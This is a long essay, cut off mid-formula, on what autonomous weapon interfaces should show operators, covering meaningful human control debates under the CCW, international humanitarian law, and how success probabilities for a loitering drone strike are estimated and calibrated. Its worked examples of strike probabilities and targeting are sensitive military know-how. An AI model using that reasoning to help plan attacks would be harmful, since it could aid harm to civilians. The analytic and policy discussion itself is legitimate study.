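# Weapon interfaces that show operators the chance of success and the options they have

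## What meaningful human control asks of a weapon's interface

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage a target without a human carrying out those steps. People still decide to launch such weapons, and often an operator supervises the weapon during use and can approve, change or stop its action. The operator works through an interface, which is the set of displays and controls that show what the weapon is doing and let the operator direct it. A pilot can look out of the cockpit window, but the operator of a drone forty kilometres away has only the screen and probably doesn't know about anything it leaves out.

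An operator would want the interface to show a success estimate and a list of actionable options. A success estimate is the probability that the system will succeed at its current task. An actionable option is a choice the operator can still carry out with the time and communications available. It is hard to see how an operator with neither of these could control the weapon, even if they can still press a button.

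Diplomats have debated meaningful human control for more than a decade. It is the requirement that people understand, direct and answer for each use of force, rather than merely press a button. Most of the debate has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

For example, an operator might supervise a loitering drone, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it dives at a target. Commanders have sent it to destroy a truck-mounted military radar parked near a road that civilians use. There are three ways to control this drone.

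| Form of control | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving each attack | Looks at the target the drone has found and authorises the dive | The drone keeps circling |
| Supervising with a veto | Watches while the drone prepares its own attack, and can stop it | The drone attacks |
| Setting limits in advance | Chooses target type, area and duration before launch | The drone attacks whatever fits the limits |

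The last column matters most for interface design. If the screen freezes, the mission fails when the drone needs the operator's approval, but the attack goes ahead when the operator only has a veto. An interface for a veto therefore has to catch the operator's attention and explain what is about to happen while there is still time to act. With limits set in advance, the interface is most useful before launch, when the operator needs to know how the drone will classify a milk tanker in the search area. A single drone could also combine these forms of control. It might require approval while its radio link works and switch to preset limits if the link is jammed, so the operator would need to know which mode it is in.

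Singapore's delegate argued on 1 September 2026 that a state can set mission parameters but can never determine the exact circumstances of an attack in advance, because the weather changes and the adversary moves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The drone's operator can specify a description of the truck and a box on the map, but nobody can specify who will be driving down the road.

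The way the operator picks the target also affects whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon system under the characterization that states adopted in September 2026. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and components that are together "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human being operating the system. According to the United Nations transcript of a formal session on the day of adoption, the Chair of the talks explained that the characterization excludes cases where personnel have themselves determined a specific target or group of targets. It does cover a system that selects its own targets within a category. A drone sent at one particular truck would therefore not count, but one sent to find any radar truck of a given type would.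 Because the test is capability, the second drone seems to count even when its operator has set it to require approval.

Sari objects that the word "capable" is too broad, since it covers even sensors and analytical software that might feed into a targeting cycle. Read that broadly, it could make an interface that helps to pick targets a component of the weapon, and states might then have to include the interface in the weapon's legal review.

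### What the operator has to judge

The questions an operator must answer about an attack come from international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Under the principle of distinction, attackers must always distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. Under proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. Under precautions in attack, they must take all feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

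Pakistan's delegation drew a useful distinction in 2025 between human judgment and human control, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean weekly 한겨레21. Judgment means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether anyone has taken the feasible steps to reduce it. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting the attack, stopping it once it is under way, or changing its method or target.

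An interface's displays roughly serve the operator's judgment, and its controls serve the operator's control of the weapon. The operator needs both, because a clear picture of the radar truck is no help if a stop command will arrive after the drone has reached the truck, and a working stop command is not much help if the operator can't see the road.

### Meaningful human control and its rivals

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in 2013, when the British advocacy group Article 36 called on the UK government to require such control over individual attacks. Others then tried to explain what "meaningful" adds to "human control".

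In a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; they have enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context; and design, testing and training together give them effective control. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against starting from an ideal of control that long-accepted weapons have never met. The warning is fair, since a gunner who fires an artillery shell over a hill cannot call it back.

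In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without really understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. Their requirements for control included predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action with a chance to intervene; and accountability. Two of these are close to interface requirements. A success estimate is meant to provide roughly the accurate information they describe about what the technology will do in a given context, and a chance to intervene in time is an option the operator can act on. Roff and Moyes did not ask for a numerical estimate on a screen, however, and an interface could meet their requirements without one.

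The main worry is still the operator who merely presses a button. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that putting a human in front of a machine does not automatically reduce the risks.

Under US Department of Defense policy, the people who command and operate a weapon should instead be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. What counts as appropriate varies with the system and the mission. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, sets out the American delegates' reasoning. The delegates argue that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that people remain responsible in any case, and that a fixed standard of control would handicap forces whose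 adversaries don't observe one. In March 2026, while more than 70 states backed a binding standard, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Mako and Al-Thani also object that a rigid requirement could keep operators in constant manual mode and slow their response to fast threats. I don't think this objection applies to the wording that states were negotiating, which was "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

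That wording allows vetoes and preset limits. Türkiye's delegate read it the same way at the United Nations session of 4 September, saying that the references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The American standard is flexible, but Mako and Al-Thani expect it to become "more formal than substantive" without safeguards such as minimum review protocols and greater explainability. They also note that, on the American view, a defensive counter-drone system may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a complex urban setting. A loitering drone beside a civilian road is closer to the case that needs more input, whichever formula one prefers.

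Russia accepts human control as an important element of compliance with the law, but its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods of such control", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under this approach, no international text would specify a weapon's interface.

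For a designer, the formulas differ less than the diplomacy suggests. The Lieber Institute article describes American policy as requiring that commanders and operators be able to understand, intervene in and override system functions when necessary, which is most of what Roff and Moyes wanted. The dispute is mainly over whether the duty binds states and who decides when an operator understands enough.

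### What the official texts require

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012. The Lieber Institute article from May 2026 dates the directive's update to 2023, and a separate working paper, Sari (2026), cites the version of 25 January 2023. That version appears to have still been current well into 2026.

The directive requires an interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators", to give feedback on the system's status, and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. For the drone, status could mean little more than battery level, radio link and current mode. A broad reading could include the drone's chance of hitting this truck, but the clause doesn't require it. Activating and deactivating are also about the fewest options a weapon could have. An operator might also want to delay the dive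 by a minute, or send the drone around to approach from the other side of the road.

The UN wording is even shorter. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is a draft circulated in December 2025 by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the forum where states negotiated. Under its interface clause, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" to promote responsibility and accountability and to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the paragraph because it supports users' functional understanding, which the coalition treats as a key component of meaningful human control.

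Several other clauses in the December draft bear on what an operator needs to see:

- States should test and evaluate these weapons, "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments".
- They should prevent or mitigate automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, despite contrary evidence. Stop Killer Robots calls this bias a threat to meaningful human control.
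- They should limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
- They should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

Because of that "and/or", a drone that nobody can recall could satisfy the clause if it destroys itself when its battery runs down. No clause in the draft mentions a probability of success. The draft calls for people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations in its expected use, but through testing, guidance and training before the mission. Only the interface clause concerns what the operator learns during the mission.

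One prohibition went further by barring states from using a weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in attack, as the law requires in the circumstances of use. To comply, someone would have to judge what the drone will do near this road today, and a success estimate would naturally help inform that judgment. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), listed this prohibition among the elements that states must keep. It also defended a requirement in the July draft that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

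States adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. 한겨레21 compared it with the June draft and found that both provisions were gone, along with the limit on the number of engagements and the rule that a weapon's mission parameters may not change substantially without human action or approval. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing a weapon's effects. The United States called the prohibition redundant. Austria replied that the prohibition had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

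The argument over predictability was more relevant to success estimates. Türkiye said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability. A delegate from the University of Nottingham defined predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. A probability with accurate error bars would meet that definition without promising certainty, so Türkiye's objection does not apply to such an estimate.

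It is harder to tell what happened to the clauses on interfaces, automation bias and testing. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript from two days before adoption shows that the testing clause no longer included the word "realistic". Australia and Mexico wanted to restore it. Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations only "when necessary". The draft still contained the paragraphs on bias and the paragraph on responsibility that had included the interface clause in December.

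In a later summary to the preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript, the Chair confirmed that the adopted report contains measures on risk mitigation, responsibility and accountability. The summary does not cover individual clauses, so it does not show whether the report still contains the exact phrase "understandable human-machine interfaces". Designers who need the exact wording can check the report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

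The adopted text also changed the earlier drafts' "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". 한겨레21 reports that Portugal and Pakistan were among those who resisted the change, because it lets a reader interpret "control" as something a machine could exercise without a human. A timer or a geographical fence built into the drone might then count as control, even if the operator has no way to intervene.

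Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Instead, the CCW's review conference extended the talks for two years on 21 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a stricter text. For at least the next two years, any binding interface requirement will have to come from national policy.

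### Able to hit the truck, and right to hit it

A weapon can "act meaningfully" in two senses, which an interface can easily fail to distinguish. In the physical sense, the drone can find the truck, track it, reach it and destroy the radar. In the purposive sense, doing so would serve the operator's lawful aim.

Suppose the interface shows a 90% chance of destroying the radar, and a bus then stops on the road beside the truck. The drone may be just as likely to hit the truck as before, so the figure could correctly stay at 90%, but the attack may have become disproportionate. Conversely, the road may be empty and the radar plainly a lawful target, but the wind has risen and the drone will probably miss, with the warhead landing somewhere the operator did not choose.

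The radar truck is a fairly easy case for distinction. The ICRC lists military radars among objects that are military objectives by nature, unlike a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and returns to civilian use before the strike. It wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the risk of striking something that has regained its protection is much lower. This restriction helps with the truck but doesn't protect the people on the road next to it, so the operator still has to judge proportionality and keep looking for reasons to call off the attack.

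Test data can support a number for success in the physical sense, but there is no comparable number for success in the purposive sense. The December GGE on LAWS draft assigned the assessment of legal obligations to a human. An interface can inform that assessment by showing where the bus is, how old the picture is, and how many seconds remain before a command to break off would no longer reach the drone in time.

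## How a system estimates its chance of success

Fighter pilots were shown part of a success estimate long before anyone proposed one for autonomous weapons. Cockpit displays for air-to-air missiles typically show the target's distance on a scale, with marks for the longest and shortest distances from which a missile fired now could reach it. The aircraft's computer calculates these distances from the altitude, speed and direction of both aircraft. Some displays add an inner mark for the distance at which the missile should still catch a target that turns and flies away.

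The marks are reliable only if the missile performs like the computer's model and the radar has measured the target correctly. The outermost mark generally also depends on the target continuing to fly as it is now. The display shows only whether the missile can reach the target, not how likely it is to. The calculation doesn't cover whether the target is an enemy aircraft or whether the missile would bring it down.

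In a NASA experiment reported in *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival*, Trujillo showed nine people a simulated drone heading for a "gate", a point it had to reach at a set time. The software projected the drone's arrival from its average velocity over the previous five seconds. The display coloured the prediction green if it fell within set limits and red otherwise, and the fullest version added a range of possible errors with their likelihood as percentages. Trujillo generated the drone's wobble from the equations of a chaotic electronic circuit because the circuit's output provably stays within certain bounds, which nobody can prove about real wind. The percentages covered only arrival, so they could be high even if the drone was heading to the wrong place.

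### Three things that have to go right

The loitering drone in the radar example has to pick out a vehicle that really is the radar truck, reach that vehicle, and disable the radar when the warhead goes off. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(right vehicle) × P(arrival, given the right vehicle) × P(effect, given the right vehicle and arrival)

This is the product rule, which is exact as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. In an invented example, a drone reaches its chosen vehicle 90% of the time, and 90% of the drones that arrive disable it. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. An operator who is certain about the vehicle can use 81% as the success estimate.

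One team might test the drone's flight and another its warhead, each across a typical mix of weather, and a designer might then multiply the two average success rates. That works only if the failures are unrelated. They would be related if, for example, one day in five were windy and gusts both pushed the drone off course and spoiled the angle at which it strikes.

| | Arrival | Effect, if it arrives | Both |
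| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm day (four in five) | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Windy day (one in five) | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Average over all days | 90% | 90% | 83% |

Multiplying the averages gives 81%, which is close to the long-run figure of 83% but much too low on a calm day and more than double the true chance on a windy one. The error matters even more if a commander sends two drones for safety. If their failures were unrelated, both drones would fail 0.19 × 0.19, or 3.6%, of the time. On a windy day, both fail 41% of the time. Jamming or a wrong map could also make both drones fail.

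*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes applying this kind of reasoning to an armed drone. It treats a mission as a sequence of tasks, each with its own probability of success. If any task's probability falls below a threshold, the onboard software requests permission to abort and return to base. The proposal assumes that the conditional probabilities are already known, but estimating them is most of the difficulty. Checking tasks one at a time can also miss risk that builds up over the mission. With a threshold of 85%, five tasks at 90% each would all pass, although the chance of completing all five is only 59%.

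*CAPEX* (2026) describes a way to estimate a robot's chance of reaching each waypoint in a plan, given that it has reached all the earlier ones. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, plans the waypoints and outputs a confidence level for each. The software then corrects those figures using the robot's record on previous attempts at the same task. After the first waypoint, the robot continues only up to the next one whose corrected probability is too low, then looks again and replans. A loitering drone could update its estimate this way while it circles, but not after impact.

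### How many flagged vehicles are targets

The first term of the product, the chance that the drone has identified the right vehicle, is the easiest to get wrong. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines.

Suppose that 1 in 20 of the vehicles the drone examines is a radar truck. Its detector flags 95% of radar trucks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. Out of 2,000 vehicles, 100 are radar trucks, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 1,900 are vehicles such as milk tankers and buses, and the detector flags 95 of those too. Only half of the flagged vehicles are radar trucks, even though the detector classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly.

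The full estimate is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 41%. An interface that left out identification would show 81% for the same attack. If the drone flies and strikes equally well whichever vehicle it has picked, there is also a 41% chance that it will destroy the wrong vehicle and a 19% chance that it will fail to disable the vehicle it picked. A single success percentage hides the difference between these two failures, which would probably matter a great deal to an operator.

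With the same detector, a flagged vehicle is less likely to be a target on roads where radar trucks are rarer. If half the vehicles were radar trucks, 95% of the flagged ones would be targets and the estimated chance of success would be 77%. If only 1 in 100 were, the figures would be 16% and 13%. Nobody can look up the true share of radar trucks on a given road at a given time, and an enemy can change it by putting out decoys.

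If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's, the chance that the vehicle is a target rises from 50% to 95%. But a tarpaulin that makes a milk tanker look like a radar truck might cause both sensors to make the same mistake, in which case the second flag barely raises that chance.

### Counting past trials

The most direct way to get the other two terms is to test the weapon. The task success rate is the share of past trials of a task, under stated conditions, in which the system did what its users intended. If a drone reached its target in 19 of 20 trials, its task success rate is 95%, and a designer might be tempted to show that figure on the screen.

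If a drone succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from roughly 75% to 99.9%. Statisticians conventionally calculate this interval by ruling out rates that would make a result at least this good, or at least this bad, less than 2.5% likely. A drone with a true rate of 75% would get at least 19 successes in 20 about 2.4% of the time, so 75% is just outside the interval.

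The uncertainty grows when the terms are multiplied. Suppose each 90% figure in the running example comes from 18 successes in 20 trials. Each true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%, so the 81% could in principle be as low as 47% or as high as 98%. Those extremes are unlikely, since both rates would have to be at the same end of their range, but "81%" suggests far more precision than 20 trials can support. Estimating a rate near 95% to within two percentage points takes about 450 trials, and every full trial of a loitering munition uses up a drone.

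The conditions of past trials can matter more than their number. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), an announcement from the Pentagon's research agency, describes a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The other has 99% accuracy but fewer than 100 runs. If each run counts as one trial, the first car's true accuracy is probably between 88% and 92%. If the second car succeeded in 98 of 99 runs, its range would be about 94% to almost 100%. So the passenger should pick the less experienced car, unless its runs took place in lighter rain or on emptier streets.

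A success rate is an average over whatever conditions the testers included. Drones that hit their targets in 95% of desert trials may do worse above a wet road lined with trees. Splitting the trials by weather and terrain gives more relevant rates but leaves fewer trials in each group. Twenty trials split four ways give almost no information about any one condition.

Robotics researchers face the same shortage. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a failure monitor that needed 50 successful runs in each simulated setting and may need more for more varied tasks. When the robot's training demonstrations were reused to save effort, the monitor flagged successful runs as failures.

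### Simulating the mission

Simulation can compensate for the shortage of trials. The software starts from the current situation, simulates the mission many times with random variation in factors such as wind and sensor noise, and counts how often the drone succeeds. Unlike a past success rate, the resulting estimate is specific to the current target and weather.

Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, built a simulator around a neural network that learns to predict the next state of the world from previous states and actions. They trained it on recordings of random actions. To make a forecast, they gave it one real observation, let the machine's own planner choose actions inside the simulation, and repeated this up to 100 times. In one task, a jointed arm had to push a ball to a target, and the forecasts yielded the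 statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The same forecasts could also be used to estimate other probabilities, such as that of the ball exceeding a certain speed (4% in one case).

The researchers compared the forecasts with what happened from 1,000 starting positions, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The learned simulator scored 0.088 on the ball task, against 0.162 for a network that could predict only one future for each start. It did well even when the researchers secretly varied the strength of the arm. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, it scored a less impressive 0.145.

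Both tasks were simple and took place entirely on a computer. Acharya and colleagues also point out that their forecasts account for randomness in the training data but not for gaps in what the network has learned, which matter most in conditions unlike those it was trained on. More runs don't fix this, because they reduce only sampling error. For a result of 83%, that error is about seven percentage points with 100 runs and less than one with 10,000, but the estimate would still be wrong if the simulated wind were too gentle.

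### Machines that assess their own competence

A system could also check whether its forecast can be trusted. The most developed scheme for this is Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) explains it most fully, using the example of a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang hunts for it. A supervisor who doesn't know how the software works has to decide whether to send the truck out. The scheme breaks the truck's competence into five factors, which would apply to the radar drone roughly as follows.

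| Factor | Question | A problem it might reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with user intent | Did the software turn the instructions into the right task? | The operator wants the radar disabled, but the software is trying to destroy the truck |
| Model and data validity | Do the software's predictions match what the sensors record? | The wind is stronger than the model allows |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this problem? | The onboard processor is too slow to compare enough routes |
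| Expected outcome | How do the forecast results compare with what the user wants? | Most simulated dives miss |
| Past performance | What do earlier missions add? | Other drones lost their radio link in this valley |

Israelsen and colleagues work out calculations for only two of these, expected outcome and solver quality.

To calculate the **expected outcome** score, the software simulates the mission many times and compares each result with a threshold the user considers acceptable. Let G be the average amount by which runs beat the threshold, counting runs that fall short as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting runs that beat the threshold as zero. In its simplest form, the score is (G − L) / (G + L). It ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to +1, when every run beats the threshold.

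This score depends on how badly things go as well as how often they go badly. That can be useful, but operators need to know it because the score is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose the drone has to disable the radar within ten minutes. In 90 of 100 simulated runs it finishes one minute early, and in the other 10 it finishes nine minutes late. G and L are both 0.9, so the score is 0, even though the drone met the deadline in 90% of the runs.

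Turning the score into words can make the confusion worse. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) ran 100 simulations of a robot crossing a grid full of craters and converted its score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". They labelled scores near zero "fair" and explained that the robot was equally likely to exceed or fall short of expectations. That explanation would be false for the drone with the 90% record. When only success or failure matters, a designer can avoid the problem by showing the share of simulated runs that succeed.

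**Solver quality.** A planner with limited time may settle for a poor plan. To detect this, Israelsen and colleagues compare the planner with a slower one that they trust. On a road map with 13 junctions, the trusted planner looked 9 moves ahead, and planners that looked between 6 and 10 moves ahead did about as well. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead matched it. A planner that is good enough for one map can therefore be inadequate for another. Running the slow planner before each mission would lose the time that the faster one saves, so the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict how well the slow planner would do.

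Checking the model against reality requires records from real missions, which don't exist before the first flight in a new area. Once the drone is flying, the software could recalculate the expected outcome after a series of observations that the model rated as very unlikely. Past performance could include lessons from other vehicles. In the doughnut example, if the gang switched to ambushes when fuel got expensive, another company's truck might encounter them first. Neither factor has a complete method yet.

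Alignment with intent is the hardest to check. The software's description of the task must include everything relevant and rank outcomes as the user would. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can check whether the description leaves out something relevant. The radar drone's task description could omit civilian buses and still get excellent scores on everything else while a bus is parked beside the truck.

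The factors also depend on one another. A low expected outcome might mean that the mission is hard or that the planner ran out of time, so the operator also needs the planner's score to know whether to wait or give up. A high expected outcome is unreliable if the model is wrong. McGinley and Ahmed's *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* sketches a lunar rover display that would let users see the forecast results behind the score and how different thresholds change the score. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting either all the factors or only the worst one, but they haven't settled on a method.

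The more basic problem is that most of the data for the scores comes from the machine's own model of the task, so a bad enough model can produce a confident but mistaken assessment. Israelsen and colleagues accept this and recommend checking the forecasts against real outcomes, for example with the Brier score.

#### The DARPA programme and Draper's drone

Much of this research had military funding. DARPA launched its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme in January 2019 because autonomous systems could not report when changing conditions, such as bad weather or poor light, were making them less competent. The programme asked contractors to specify measures for validating their systems. According to Israelsen and colleagues, these included whether an assessment covered everything that affects competence, whether it got the size of each effect right, whether it predicted performance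 accurately, and whether the machine then kept to the level of competence it had stated. A weapon's success estimate should arguably pass all four tests.

Military & Aerospace Electronics (2019) reported plans to demonstrate the technology on military platforms. DARPA's *CAML* page now lists the programme as complete but describes no results.

The programme's drone work was a simulation. Draper, an engineering laboratory in Massachusetts, describes a surveillance drone that had to collect data from a radio tower without an adversary detecting it. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the drone's software generate a series of predicted flights before launch, using a learned model of the world. They scored the flights by the planner's internal reward and by outcomes that a person would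 recognise. The outcomes are much closer to what an operator could use, because "reward above 400" means nothing to someone who wants to know whether the drone will come back with the data. Forecasting would be harder for a strike drone, because the forecast would also have to cover whether the target is the right one and what the warhead will do.

### Why a classifier's confidence is a poor substitute

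A neural network that classifies images already produces percentages without any of this work. It gives each class it knows a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. An interface could display "radar truck, 97%" on that basis alone, but the number may not match the actual chance that the label is correct.

The first problem is that the percentages have to add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of the classes. A network whose only classes are radar trucks, tanks and buses has to divide the whole 100% among those three when the object is a milk tanker.

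The percentages may also be poorly calibrated. A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match outcomes, so that tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues argued that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. One of their remedies was temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single number chosen to make the percentages fit a separate set of labelled examples. According to Zollo and Zemel's *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), later research found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated and easier to correct, so the 2017 result shouldn't be assumed to apply to all neural networks. Calibration was still a problem when conditions changed.

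A change in the base rate alone can make a display miscalibrated. Suppose engineers test a drone's detector on images in which half the vehicles are radar trucks. Of the vehicles it flags, 95% are radar trucks, so a display that shows "95%" is well calibrated. On a road where only 1 in 20 vehicles is a radar truck, the display should show 50% for the same detector.

Even a perfect class probability would cover only the first of the three terms. Networks that control robots also assign probabilities to their own actions, but those aren't estimates of success either. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random while moving an empty arm. The robot may be very uncertain about whether to open or close the gripper during that movement, but the choice doesn't affect the task. More worryingly,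 a robot can keep assigning high probabilities to its actions after it has missed its grasp, as *CalVLA* (2026) notes.

Zollo and Zemel tested four robot-control models on simulated household tasks. For the models they followed through whole tasks, action probabilities generally became better calibrated until about halfway through, then stopped improving or got worse. Near the end, a model could still assign a high probability to its next movement even after the robot had failed beyond recovery. With a weapon, the operator has the least time to notice such an error at this stage.

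*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares action probabilities with an estimate fitted to recorded successes and failures. Before the robot moved, the action probabilities differed from the actual success rates by 21 percentage points on average, and the fitted estimate by 3. Halfway through the task, the action probabilities were closer, with an average difference of 9 points against 12 for the fitted estimate. The fitted estimate still had a clearly better Brier score at that point because it was better at separating runs that would succeed from runs that would fail.

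With a second robot model, Huang and colleagues also tried using the average success rate as the estimate every time. This method had the lowest calibration error of any they compared, under 2 points, but it was no better than chance at picking out failures. A weapon interface that always displayed "81%" could be well calibrated over a year and still not help the operator judge any particular attack.

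### Estimates under unfamiliar conditions

Detecting unfamiliar conditions is different from predicting failure because, as *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out, robots often succeed in situations they haven't seen before. The paper's method therefore raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also unusually uncertain. There is a mathematical limit on how often the method will raise false alarms, but it applies to successful runs under familiar conditions and doesn't cover how many failures the method will miss.

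Some methods give a warning level but no probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tests whether tasks with higher uncertainty at the first observation have lower success rates, including when the researchers reword the robot's instructions. A measure could pass that test by ranking every task correctly, but an operator still would not know whether the riskiest task succeeds 70% of the time or 20%.

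Huang and colleagues got usable probabilities in changed conditions, including new layouts, lighting and camera positions, but only after recalibrating their estimate on labelled successes and failures from each altered set of tasks. Even then, when the lighting or the wording of instructions changed, the system appeared to give a very high chance of success to a few attempts that failed. With a real robot arm, the average calibration error was about 10 percentage points over 151 attempts. It was largest, at 16 points, for folding a towel, which the robot managed half the time.

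Weapons are hard to recalibrate this way. A laboratory can move the lamp and run the robot another fifty times, but a drone unit that meets a new kind of camouflage has no labelled successes and failures to learn from. It would have to collect them by carrying out attacks. Until it has some, the display should probably show "no reliable estimate" for that target and name the condition that the tests didn't cover.

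## What a success estimate does not tell the operator

Even if engineers could make the drone's success estimate perfectly calibrated, it wouldn't follow that the operator controls the drone. The argument that it does runs like this:

1. The estimate is accurate, so the operator knows what the weapon can do here.
2. Someone who knows what a weapon can do can foresee the effects of using it.
3. Someone who foresees the effects and goes ahead has chosen them, so the decision and its consequences are theirs.
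4. The operator is therefore in control.

Even a calibrated success estimate is useful to the operator only if today's attack resembles the attacks the estimate was based on. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini discussed this problem in a 2021 article on meaningful human control. They started from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls an outcome if giving the order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and withholding the order would prevent it. Himmelreich accepts that the outcome may be only a probability. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must still be confident of having an accurate picture of the battlefield. They doubt that this is possible for a weapon such as the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for radars. In that time the enemy could move a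 radar next to a school.

A success estimate is only the probability of one event, and an attack has other effects whether or not that event happens.

### Three attacks

A success estimate can be accurate even when the target is wrong. Suppose an analyst mistakes a clinic for a command post, and the operator sends a drone to its coordinates. The interface shows a 95% chance of success, which is the correct chance that the drone will destroy the building. Including the chance of misidentification in the estimate, as in the base-rate example, helps when the drone's detector might pick the wrong vehicle, but not when the order itself is wrong.

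Neither the success estimate nor a correct identification of the building settles the judgement of distinction, which here is whether the building is a military objective. To be one, it must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that such definitions call for "values-based assessments" and can't be entirely reduced to a formula.

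A drone has a 40% chance of success against an unmanned radar, a lawful target on a bare hillside with no civilians for kilometres. The drone will probably be wasted, but that is mostly a military problem. A commander could reasonably send three drones, which would have a 78% chance of at least one success if their failures were unrelated.

The operator still has to judge, as a precaution, whether the ground is empty, including everywhere a stray drone might come down. Accuracy also matters in the legal review of a new weapon, because the law bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. But that review considers the weapon's normal or expected uses, so a 40% chance of success on this hillside doesn't decide the outcome.

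**A near-certain hit that would kill too many civilians.** The radar truck is now parked against an apartment block, and the interface shows 99%. If destroying the truck would also bring down the wall, the residents face nearly the same 99%. For any attack:

expected civilian harm = P(hit) × harm from a hit + P(miss) × harm from a miss

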